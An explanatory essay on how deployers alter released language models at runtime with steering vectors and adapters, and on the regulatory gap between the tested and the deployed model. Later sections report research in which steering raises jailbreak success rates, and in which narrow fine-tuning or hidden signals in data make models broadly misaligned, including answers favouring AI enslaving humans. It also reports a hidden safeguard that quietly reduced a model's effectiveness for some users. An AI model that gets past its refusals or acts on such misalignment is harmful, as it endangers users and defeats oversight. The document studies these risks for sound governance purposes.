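# Governing Changes That Deployers Make to AI Model Behaviour at Runtime

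## Who changes a model after its release, and why that matters to regulators

A large language model is a program that produces text by doing arithmetic on a very large set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the output. After that the weights stay fixed, and the same file serves every user. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the file takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

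An organisation that runs a released AI model can change its behaviour without retraining it. While the model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of intermediate numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to these activations, known as a steering vector, can make the replies shorter or more confident. An adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights loaded alongside the original ones, can make the replies read like a company's own letters. Both are runtime modifications, meaning changes that act on a released model while it runs and leave its stored weights as they were. They make it legally unclear whether the modified model is still the product that somebody tested and, if it is not, who is responsible for it.

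A developer releases a model by fixing one set of weights and letting others use it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes in text from a customer's software and returns the model's reply. A release normally has a version name. For example, OpenAI's retirement list includes gpt-5-2025-08-07 and two versions of the speech model gpt-4o-mini-tts, dated March and December 2025.

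Safety test results apply only to the version of the model tested. A tester sends the model a set of prompts, counts the errors or dangerous answers, and reports a rate for one set of weights under one set of conditions. Nobody can reliably calculate what that rate would be after a change to the weights or activations, so somebody has to run the test again. The documentation that a developer publishes with a model relies on these measurements and has the same limit. Regulators of cars and medical devices face a similar problem with physical products and their software, since an approval before sale covers the design that someone examined.

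### Developer, deployer and provider

The developer is the organisation that trained and released the original model, the base model. The deployer is the organisation that runs a model for its own purposes or for its customers, whether or not it changes anything. Meta is the developer of the Llama models, and a bank that runs Llama to answer its customers is a deployer. Policy papers often have a separate name for those who make changes. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else built. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further, usually on a much smaller set of data.)

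Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the "provider" bears the main legal duties for a model or system placed on the market. The provider is usually the developer, but a deployer that changes a model enough can also become one. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe the Act's deployer as essentially a "professional user" and ask when such a user becomes a provider. They find the answer fairly clear for high-risk uses and much less clear for general-purpose models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks.

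Williams and colleagues estimate that thousands of individuals, academics, start-ups and multinationals modify models. They point to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. Low cost explains much of this activity, since in the research they cite, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

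### Holding the weights

A deployer that has downloaded a model's weights has the most freedom to change it, and in practice is limited mostly by software. Companies run models on an inference engine, a program that serves many users at once as cheaply as possible. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that vLLM, a popular open-source engine, does not by itself let an operator read or alter a model's activations. The paper presents a plug-in, developed at IBM, that adds this ability. The operator writes a configuration file that specifies the layers, the steering vector and its strength, and can override these settings for a single request. The paper makes a commercial case for the tool, arguing that companies that serve models want to patch them "on-the-fly" because taking a model out of service to retrain it would disrupt everyone who depends on it.

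*EasySteer* (2025), also built on vLLM, includes ready-made steering vectors for eight application domains, and its makers present it as ready for production. The plug-in *vllm-lens* applies steering vectors and supports adapters. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) describes DwarfStar 4, a program that runs one particular open-weight model and has included steering since its first release. Eight days after that release, the steering could do little more than make the output more or less wordy.

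How many deployers are in a position to use such tools? The available counts measure traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and they disagree widely:

| Source of the count | Open-weight share of tokens | Whose traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in November | enterprises using its gateway |
| Vercel | 29% in June 2026, 56% in August | customers of its gateway |
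| Menlo Ventures | 19% in 2026, 11% a year earlier | enterprises |

The Databricks figures come from Blake (2026), *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. Databricks bases its index on anonymised data from thousands of companies that route their requests through its software. Vercel's June figure is in its *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), and the August figure is in Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The lowest current estimate comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), which also puts open models at 4% of spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which develops closed models, though its spending figure is close to the June figure from Vercel, just under 4%.

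Token shares probably overstate how many organisations are involved, because a few heavy users can shift them substantially. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, called such models "far from the norm" in companies as of August 2026, but more popular in highly regulated industries, where a gap between the tested and running versions would matter most. A company may also use an open-weight model without holding its weights, by calling one that a hosting firm runs. It can then change only what the host allows.

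The closest thing to a count of modifiers comes from *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article about the Menlo report by the Chinese news outlet 观察者网. It reports that 10% of those who build with AI did post-training in 2026, up from 6% in 2025. Post-training means further training of a finished model, so it includes adapters but not steering. Of those who did it, 91% relied on outside partners. This means a third organisation is often involved besides the developer and the deployer, and it may understand the change better than either.

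### Using a hosted fine-tuning service

Some companies sell model modification as a service. The customer uploads examples of the output it wants, the developer or a cloud company trains the model on them, and the customer then uses its own version through an API without holding the weights. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the company hosting the model can inspect the training data, refuse a job or switch a model off.

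OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and from 6 January 2027 active customers will also be unable to start new jobs. Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models. The software company Tessl, writing about OpenAI's decision, noted that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and that Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Databricks also hosts customers' fine-tuned versions of the model families it supports.

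Figures on use are old and indirect. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modifications, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. These figures count all organisations using the service, many of which may never have modified a model. With OpenAI withdrawing, some deployers that want their own adapter will presumably turn to open-weight models, where no host reviews the training data.

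### Using an interface that exposes steering

A few services let customers steer a model that someone else runs. The most accessible is Neuronpedia's, described on its *Steering* page. Users pick a concept or upload their own vector, set its strength with a slider, and see the steered reply next to the ordinary one. Software can do the same through an API limited to 240 requests an hour, which is enough for experiments but far too few for a busy service. The site also hosts a demonstration by Lu et al. (2026), *Assistant Axis*, in which visitors can chat with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 alongside a copy whose activations are capped to keep it closer to its role as an assistant.

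Commercial offers have been few, and some have not lasted. Anthropic gave selected developers a test version of a steering API that was not intended for production use, The Decoder reported. The interpretability company Goodfire pitched its own API to engineers in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* in November 2024, arguing that changing a feature inside the model is as easy as testing a new prompt. It marked the API as deprecated in February 2026. Guide Labs has built a model for steering, Steerling-8B, which lets users add or suppress concepts while it runs, according to *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026). A platform based on the model opened by invitation in June 2026 as a research preview (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*).

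Companies can also build such an interface for themselves on open weights. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes how Ramp did so with Google's Gemma 3 27B. Ramp first chose a smaller model, but it was unstable under steering. After switching, Ramp tested 1,280 configurations to decide which layers to steer and how strongly. A vector may take little effort to make, but Ramp had to do a lot of testing to get it to work reliably.

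Nobody seems to have counted the deployers that steer a model in production, but there are reasons to think they are few. Goedecke observes that large developers can train the behaviour they want, that API customers cannot access the activations, and that for most simple purposes an instruction in the prompt works as well. He also thought in May 2026 that this might be starting to change, because open-weight models had only just become good enough to be worth steering. Adapters are more established and currently give regulators more to deal with. Steering is the harder test for the rules because it needs so little computation and leaves so little trace.

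### The tested version and the version in use

Hacker and Holweg argue that the developer should test the base model in a generic setting with standard benchmarks, and that whoever customises it should test the adapted model in the setting where it will be used. Keeping a copy of the base model helps to trace faults, because if the unmodified model does not misbehave under standard test conditions, the customisation or the context is the more likely cause. The scheme is sensible, but it assumes that the deployer is able to test the adapted model.

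Many deployers cannot reliably check how their changes affect a model's safeguards. As Williams and colleagues point out, a deployer may weaken these safeguards without noticing because it has only partial knowledge of how the developer built the model. A deployer that works through an API may also lack the access needed to repair any damage it finds. Having the model's weights helps with access, but adds little knowledge of how the model was built. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for the training data. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered did not know, or could not say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight. These enterprises would have trouble finding the right test results for their models, let alone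 repeating the tests.

The developer cannot foresee every change that others will make to its model, and may never hear of them. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), notes that the EU AI Act does not oblige a modifier to inform the original provider. It is therefore possible that nobody updates the model's documentation after a small modification, even though fine-tuning on new data can bring new biases and risks. Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. This works for a commercial licence, but it is much harder for a model that anyone can download, because the developer may not know that the deployer exists.

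Runtime modifications make the gap harder to see. An inspector who compared a deployer's copy of the weights with the developer's would find them identical, because the steering vector is stored in a configuration file and the adapter in a separate file. With a tool such as vLLM Hook, the settings can also differ between requests, so two people using the same model in the same minute can get replies from differently steered versions. Version names like those on OpenAI's list don't record the steering vector, the adapter or the settings used for each request.

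There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce" and suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a given injury.

### The clinic

A chain of clinics downloads a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model and runs it on its own servers to draft replies to patients' messages. The developer tested the model before release and published the results. The clinics' staff find the drafts too cautious, with qualifications in nearly every sentence, so the chain's engineers add a steering vector to reduce the hedging. Later they train a small adapter on the chain's own letters and use it alongside the steering vector. The downloaded weights remain unchanged, and the developer doesn't know about either addition.

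Then a patient writes in and describes symptoms that include warning signs. The reply tells the patient, confidently, to wait.

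## What counts as a runtime modification

The clinic chain's steering vector and its adapter are both runtime modifications because they act on a released model while it runs and leave its stored weights unchanged. Removing such a change therefore restores the base model exactly. A change that meets these conditions counts regardless of who makes it or how large its effect is.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) groups these methods more broadly. It defines adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, which includes prompts, steering and retraining. That definition suits an engineer choosing between methods, but a regulator could hardly use it to decide what needs a new test, because a one-line instruction in the prompt would count as adaptation just as a complete retraining would.

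### How steering works

Each layer of a language model adds its own result to the list of numbers, called activations, that it receives, and the model predicts the next token from the final list. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) uses models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Many traits of a text correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, so steering can make a trait stronger in the output by moving the list in that direction.

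Engineers find a direction by comparing texts that differ mainly in the trait. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this for brevity in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They ran models on prompts that invite long answers and on prompts with an instruction to answer very briefly, and recorded the activations at the last token of the user's message. They then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, which gave one vector per layer.

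The arithmetic is easy to follow if a layer produces only three numbers. Suppose the clinic chain's engineers run two confident letters and two hedged ones through such a model:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Confident letter 1 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Confident letter 2 | (4, 1, 2) |
| Average of the confident letters | (3, 1, 1) |
| Hedged letter 1 | (1, 3, 0) |
| Hedged letter 2 | (1, 5, 2) |
| Average of the hedged letters | (1, 4, 1) |

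Subtracting the hedged average from the confident average gives the steering vector v = (2, −3, 0). The third number varies from letter to letter, perhaps with the subject, but its average is the same in both groups and cancels out. With real data the cancellation is never perfect, so a vector for confidence will usually include a little of some other feature.

While the model runs, the software multiplies v by a chosen strength, α, and adds the result to the layer's activation h:

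h′ = h + αv

If a draft reply produces h = (1, 4, 2) and α is 0.5, the new activation is (2, 2.5, 2), which is closer to the confident average. If α is 2, the new activation is (5, −2, 2), and its first two numbers are outside the range the engineers recorded. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, think strong steering makes text incoherent because the later layers receive activations like this one, which are unlike those the model produced in training.

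Lee and colleagues obtained a vector another way. They combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer to make 10,000 contrasting pairs, and took the direction in which the resulting activations varied most. Finding the right layers and strength took longer than making the vector, although most of their experiments were still done within an hour.

The strength at which a steering vector is applied can matter as much as the vector itself. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These results show that a vector alone doesn't fully describe a modification. A full description also gives the layers, the strength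 and any other vectors in use. Hewitt was looking for vectors like these, so his results don't show that ordinary vectors often behave this way.

### Steering only when a condition holds

Plain steering affects every text. When Lee and colleagues steered a small model towards refusing harmful requests, it also refused to name two countries that use the euro. Their remedy was a second vector, c, which they made from texts that meet a condition and texts that don't. The software adds v only if the current activation is similar enough to c:

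h′ = h + f(s)αv, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely h lines up with c, and θ is a threshold. Suppose the engineers want to steer only drafts that are already heading towards hedging. In the example, activations for hedged letters have a high second number, so the engineers choose c = (0, 1, 0) and set θ to 0.8. For h = (1, 4, 2), s is about 0.87, so the software steers. For h = (4, 1, 2), s is about 0.22, so the activation stays as it is.

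In Lee and colleagues' version, once the condition holds, the vector applies to the rest of the reply. This allows rules such as refusing every request that isn't about legal advice. Changing the comparison from "greater than" to "less than" steers exactly the texts the original rule left alone. A one-character edit to the settings can therefore swap which patients get the steered drafts.

Later methods vary the strength of steering instead of only switching it on or off. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier for each layer to estimate how much a token's activation resembles those of unwanted text. The software then steers each token in proportion to the estimate. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, this takes 8,194 arithmetic operations per token per layer, a tiny fraction of the layer's own computation.

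### How adapters work

An adapter changes the weights that a layer effectively uses. Most of a layer's weights form matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and the layer multiplies its input by them. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a matrix W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave W frozen and train two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

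W′ = W + BA

A reduces the input to a short list of r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B expands this list back to full length. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model exactly matches the base model at first and moves away from it during training.

An adapter is much smaller than the weight matrix it modifies. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the size of an adapter as the rank times the sum of the input and output lengths, so a rank-8 adapter for this matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the full matrix. A steering vector for the same output has only 4,096 numbers.

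Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. According to *S-LoRA* (2023), which presents a system for serving thousands of adapters at once, people had already created hundreds of thousands of them.

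Unlike a constant steering vector, an adapter adds something different for each input, because the layer multiplies the input by BA. It can therefore learn more complicated changes, such as a house style that varies with the subject of the letter. But it has to be trained, whereas the engineers in the example needed only averages and a subtraction.

### The same change in different places

In several cases, steering and fine-tuning differ only in where the numbers that make the change are stored, even though steering sounds like a change to the model's behaviour and fine-tuning like a change to the model itself.

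A typical layer calculates Wx + b, where x is the input and b, the bias, is a fixed list of numbers. If software adds αv to the output, the result is Wx + b + αv. An engineer gets exactly the same result by storing b + αv in place of b. Xu and colleagues use this identity to write steering, adapters and fine-tuning as versions of one formula.

A change to a layer's bias can reproduce a constant offset, but a change to its weight matrix W cannot, because a matrix multiplied by a list of zeros always gives zeros. Glass and colleagues are referring to the matrices when they write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". Most layers in Llama models have no bias, so an engineer would first have to add one.

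Steering can also scale an activation along a direction instead of adding to it. Suppose the engineers want to halve the second number in the example because it tracks hedging. The software can halve it after the layer has calculated it, which turns (1, 4, 2) into (1, 2, 2). Alternatively, an engineer can halve every weight in the second row of W, since in a layer without a bias that row alone produces the second number. The outputs are the same for every possible input. For a direction d of length one, and a share a of the trait to remove, the general form of the edit is:

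W′ = W − a d dᵀW

Mathematicians call this a rank-one edit because every row of the matrix it subtracts is a multiple of a single row. Glass and colleagues used a plus sign instead, to amplify brevity, and stored the change in the weights of five models. On prompts that asked for a brief summary, the average reply fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Unlike adding, scaling can't create a trait that is absent.

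Merging an adapter is simpler still. The deployer calculates W + BA once and saves the result as the new matrix. Hu and colleagues designed the method to allow this, because a merged adapter adds no delay when the model runs. To undo the merge, the deployer subtracts BA.

A widely circulated blog post has already confused these forms. It described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by rewriting parts of its weights without training, and presented this as a new way of programming neural networks. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to steering. Astra had built a direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, because the small model tended to get stuck in loops. The edited weights push the activations along this direction, with a strength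 that depends on the activations themselves.

Engineers also convert one form of modification into another. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns steering vectors into rank-one weight edits, producing a standalone model that needs no special software. One reason for doing this is that fast inference engines rely on a fixed sequence of calculations, which steering interrupts. The conversion is inexact by design, because it concentrates the change in the parts of the model that contribute most to the trait. *First-Order Steering* (2026) goes the other way and derives steering vectors from adapters. Because an adapter's effect varies with the input, a constant vector can only approximate it, so the method finds the vectors that fit best over a sample of activations.

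### Where the equivalence fails

A bias applies to every token of every text, so it can't reproduce a vector that is active only when a condition holds or only for some tokens. For the same reason, it can't reproduce the gradual version by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues.

Conditional steering could still be built into the weights, at least approximately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an ordinary neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", which adds one fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron responds to the text. An engineer could in principle add a neuron that responds to the chosen condition. That neuron would probably only approximate a sharp threshold, and the model would have a part that the base model lacks.

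Some methods train a steering function whose direction changes with the input. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared this kind of steering with fine-tuning and found that the two match closely only while the changes are small. A layer adds its own contribution, F(x), to its input, x, and passes on the sum. The methods differ because fine-tuning the layer can rescale F(x) without changing x, while steering after the addition changes both together. Even so, their steering came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. This suggests that a deployer could use either method for much the same purpose, though similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere.

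### Why a rule about weights is not enough

Suppose two clinic chains train the same adapter on the same letters. One keeps it in a separate file, and the other merges it into the model's weights. Apart from tiny rounding differences, their patients receive the same drafts. A rule that applied only when the weights change would cover the second chain but not the first.

Deployers could also easily avoid such a rule by keeping an adapter separate. But the chains may have chosen without considering the law, for reasons unrelated to what patients read. Merging makes replies slightly faster, while separate adapters let one server handle many versions.

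Where a change is stored matters for some purposes. The owner of a merged model can pass it on as a single file, and the recipient may never learn how it differs from the original. A vector in a configuration file is easy to switch off, and there may be no record afterwards that it was on. Rules about record-keeping or redistribution could reasonably treat these cases differently. But whether old test results still apply depends on how the model now behaves, and where the change is stored doesn't reliably show that.

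### Other ways to change the output

Deployers can use system prompts, sampling settings, retrieval and output filters to alter what a model produces, but these are not runtime modifications. The model still performs the same calculation that the developer tested, and only the input or the handling of the result differs. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the deployer places before each user's message. Sampling settings control how the software picks the next token from the model's list of probabilities, and a higher "temperature" makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. An output filter checks the finished reply and may block or rewrite it. Full fine-tuning does change the calculation, but it is not a runtime modification either, because it produces a new set of stored weights.

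| Method | What it alters | How long it lasts | How to reverse it | Main cost | Where an inspector would find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Input text | While the text stays in the prompt | Delete the text | Extra tokens in every request | Prompt logs |
| Sampling settings | Choice of the next token | Per request | Reset the value | Almost none | Request settings |
| Retrieval | Input text | While the documents stay in the collection | Remove the documents | Building and searching the collection | Document store and prompt logs |
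| Output filter | Finished reply | While the filter runs | Switch it off | A check on every reply | The filter's code and logs |
| Steering vector | Activations | While the setting applies, down to a single request | Set α to 0 | Contrasting examples and many trials | Configuration file, if the deployer keeps it |
| Separate adapter | Weights that some layers effectively use | While the adapter is loaded | Unload the file | Training under 1% of the parameters, in typical cases | Separate adapter file |
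| Merged adapter | Stored weights | Permanent in that copy | Subtract BA or restore the base model | As for a separate adapter | Comparison with the base weights |
| Full fine-tuning | Stored weights, often all of them | Permanent in that copy | Restore the base model | Training all the parameters | Comparison with the base weights |

The line between prompts and steering is less sharp than it looks in the table. A prompt also changes the activations, since the model calculates them from the text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives the exact condition under which a prefix to the prompt and a steering vector produce the same update inside the model. A prompt is not necessarily the milder change, either. Edits to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led to public incidents in 2025. It still makes sense to separate the two because developers expect deployers to write prompts and can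 test a model with many of them before release, but a steering vector can produce activations that no prompt would.

### A ranking without steering

Hacker and Holweg rank the main customisation methods by how far they change a model. The unmodified model and custom prompts rank lowest, followed by settings such as temperature, then retrieval, and then custom GPTs, which combine retrieval with elaborate prompts. Fine-tuning, in which they include adapters, ranks higher. Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, ranks highest.

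The table has no row for steering. It could go near the bottom, beside temperature, because the steering strength α is also a number that software can set for each request, and a vector made from averages needs no training. It could also go beside fine-tuning, because steering changes the model's internal calculation and may be identical to editing the bias. Hacker and Holweg also list where somebody can influence a model, but they include only its architecture and settings, its training, and the prompts and context of use, not its activations.

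This omission matters in practice because the two authors want compliance duties to grow with both the extent of the modification and the possible harm. The clinic chain could place its adapter on their scale, but it would have to guess where to place the steering vector, which it added first and which directly affects how confident the drafts sound.

### Hard cases

A merged adapter is not a runtime modification under this definition, because the deployer's stored weights no longer match the developer's. The same adapter was a runtime modification before merging, and merging didn't change the model's replies. The definition therefore has the same weakness as a legal rule about weights. The definition is useful for describing how a deployer made a change and where to look for it, but it shouldn't decide which changes need testing.

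A vector that the deployer switches on for individual requests meets the definition, but only for those requests. To find out whether the vector affected a particular reply, an investigator needs the settings for that request. Conditional steering makes this harder because the settings may be the same for everyone, while the activations determine whether the vector applies. The investigator would have to run the original text through the model again with the same condition and threshold. Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering complicates "attribution and accountability" because operators can apply it dynamically without updating any parameters.

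Developers can also steer their own models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5, a document on the model's tests and safeguards. It described a safeguard, which users would not be able to see, for requests aimed at building frontier language models. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (the last is a family of methods that includes adapters).

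The plan met strong criticism, and Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported its reversal on 11 June. Anthropic noted in a changelog entry of the same date in its *System Card* (2026) that a previous version described the initial safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

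This kind of steering fits the definition if the base model is the unsteered one. Anthropic could have replied that it announced the safeguard with the model, so the steered behaviour was part of what it released. Which view is right depends on whether the developer tested the steered model. A deployer that builds on the developer's API has no weights or configuration file to inspect, and its product could get worse while the model's version name stayed the same.

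## What small modifications do beyond their purpose

Steering a model towards one trait, or training a small adapter for one task, often changes other behaviour as well. Researchers have studied this most closely for refusals of harmful requests. Some steering vectors with a harmless purpose make a model much more likely to answer such requests, and others make it less likely. A vector's purpose is a poor predictor of its effect on refusals, so a deployer has to test for that effect.

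The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that get a harmful answer. Researchers normally use another model to judge the answers. They either make the requests directly or use an attack, a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards.

### Vectors with a harmless purpose

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a company might plausibly use. The compliance vector was meant to stop a model refusing harmless requests, and the JSON vector to make it reply in a format that other software can read. They made the first from 100 harmless instructions and the second from 400 examples with formatting instructions, and applied each to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Both had the intended effect. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests, for example, fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON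 rose from 69% to 81%.

The researchers then gave each model 400 plainly worded harmful requests. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. Perhaps unsurprisingly, a vector meant to reduce refusals also removed refusals that the developer wanted. The JSON vector is meant to change only the format of the reply, yet it raised Llama 2's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

The paper's headline success rate of over 80% comes from combining steering with an automated attack that was already very effective. On Llama 2, this attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Steering had more room to raise the success rates of two weaker attacks on the same model. The compliance vector raised them from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%, while the JSON vector raised them to 14% and 26%. The tests of these weaker attacks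 used only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's increases amount to two and three extra harmful answers.

Xiong and colleagues think this happens because the first few words of a reply largely determine whether it becomes a refusal. A reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline, whereas one that opens with a JSON bracket usually doesn't. They found that steering changed the models' token probabilities most in the first few tokens.

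### Why a vector's purpose is a poor guide

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits that have no obvious connection with refusing. The tests ran a benchmark of 100 harmful requests on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector and the model, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Changes were usually below 15 points for plain requests and much larger under two simple attacks.

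As one might expect, vectors for openness and for sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) generally weakened refusals. But vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights strengthened them.

The vector's direction was a much better predictor of its effect on attacks. Refusal corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's activations, which researchers find as they would a steering vector, by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Li and colleagues measured how closely each steering vector lined up with this direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). In five of the six models, this measure explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected one attack's success, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

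The three-number example of the clinic chain's steering vector shows how such an overlap could matter. Suppose the model adds an urgent warning to a draft whenever a score, w · h, is above 4, where h is the activation and w = (0, 0.8, 0.6). For h = (1, 4, 2), the score is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so the draft includes the warning. The engineers' vector against hedging was v = (2, −3, 0). At a strength of 0.5, it changes the score by:

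α(w · v) = 0.5 × (−2.4) = −1.2

The score falls to 3.2 and the warning disappears, although the engineers only wanted the model to hedge less. This example is invented, and none of the studies discussed here measured whether a vector meant to reduce hedging also removes medical warnings. Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering could make models overconfident, but they didn't test for it.

Li and colleagues also found overlap in the other direction. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lines up with refusal, and it made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. If a clinic used a vector like that, its model would decline to answer ordinary questions in its drafts.

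### Changes that an exam would miss

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at a wider range of behaviour. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with three separate aims: to make the models answer harmful requests, make fewer false statements, or show less bias. They then compared the steered and unsteered models on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects was:

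E = √[(1/n) Σ(y′ᵢ − yᵢ)²]

Here yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the model's scores on test i before and after steering, and n is the number of tests outside the intended target. Squaring the differences keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. But the measure can hide large changes on individual tests. A value of 10 could mean that every score moved by 10 points, or that a quarter moved by 20 and the rest stayed the same.

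Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations unnecessarily, were the most vulnerable and got worse by as much as 76%. That was the worst case among many combinations of method, model and aim, and few deployers would share its aim of making a model answer harmful requests. Average side effects were much smaller, at a little over 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models for the most affected kind of behaviour.

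Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so a company that checked only whether its steered model could still answer exam questions would miss most of the change. It would also have trouble guessing what else to check, because steering toward the same goal can have opposite side effects in different models. For example, steering models away from contradicting the supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

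### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some favoured AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The share was about 50% with GPT-4.1.

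The researchers ran controls to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the intention the examples seem to express matters more than the code itself.

A single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, can cause emergent misalignment, according to work by Turner and others that Betley and colleagues cite. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers. Turner's group also got misalignment rates of up to 40% from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligning a model with a rank-32 adapter took roughly 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end chip.

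It is unclear whether a deployer could do this by accident, because most of the experiments used artificial data that was bad throughout. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. A clinic's own letters presumably contain far fewer errors.

Training on text generated by another model is riskier, because inspecting the text may not reveal the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers misaligned a copy of GPT-4.1, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, even though a fine-tuning host inspecting them would have found only numbers.

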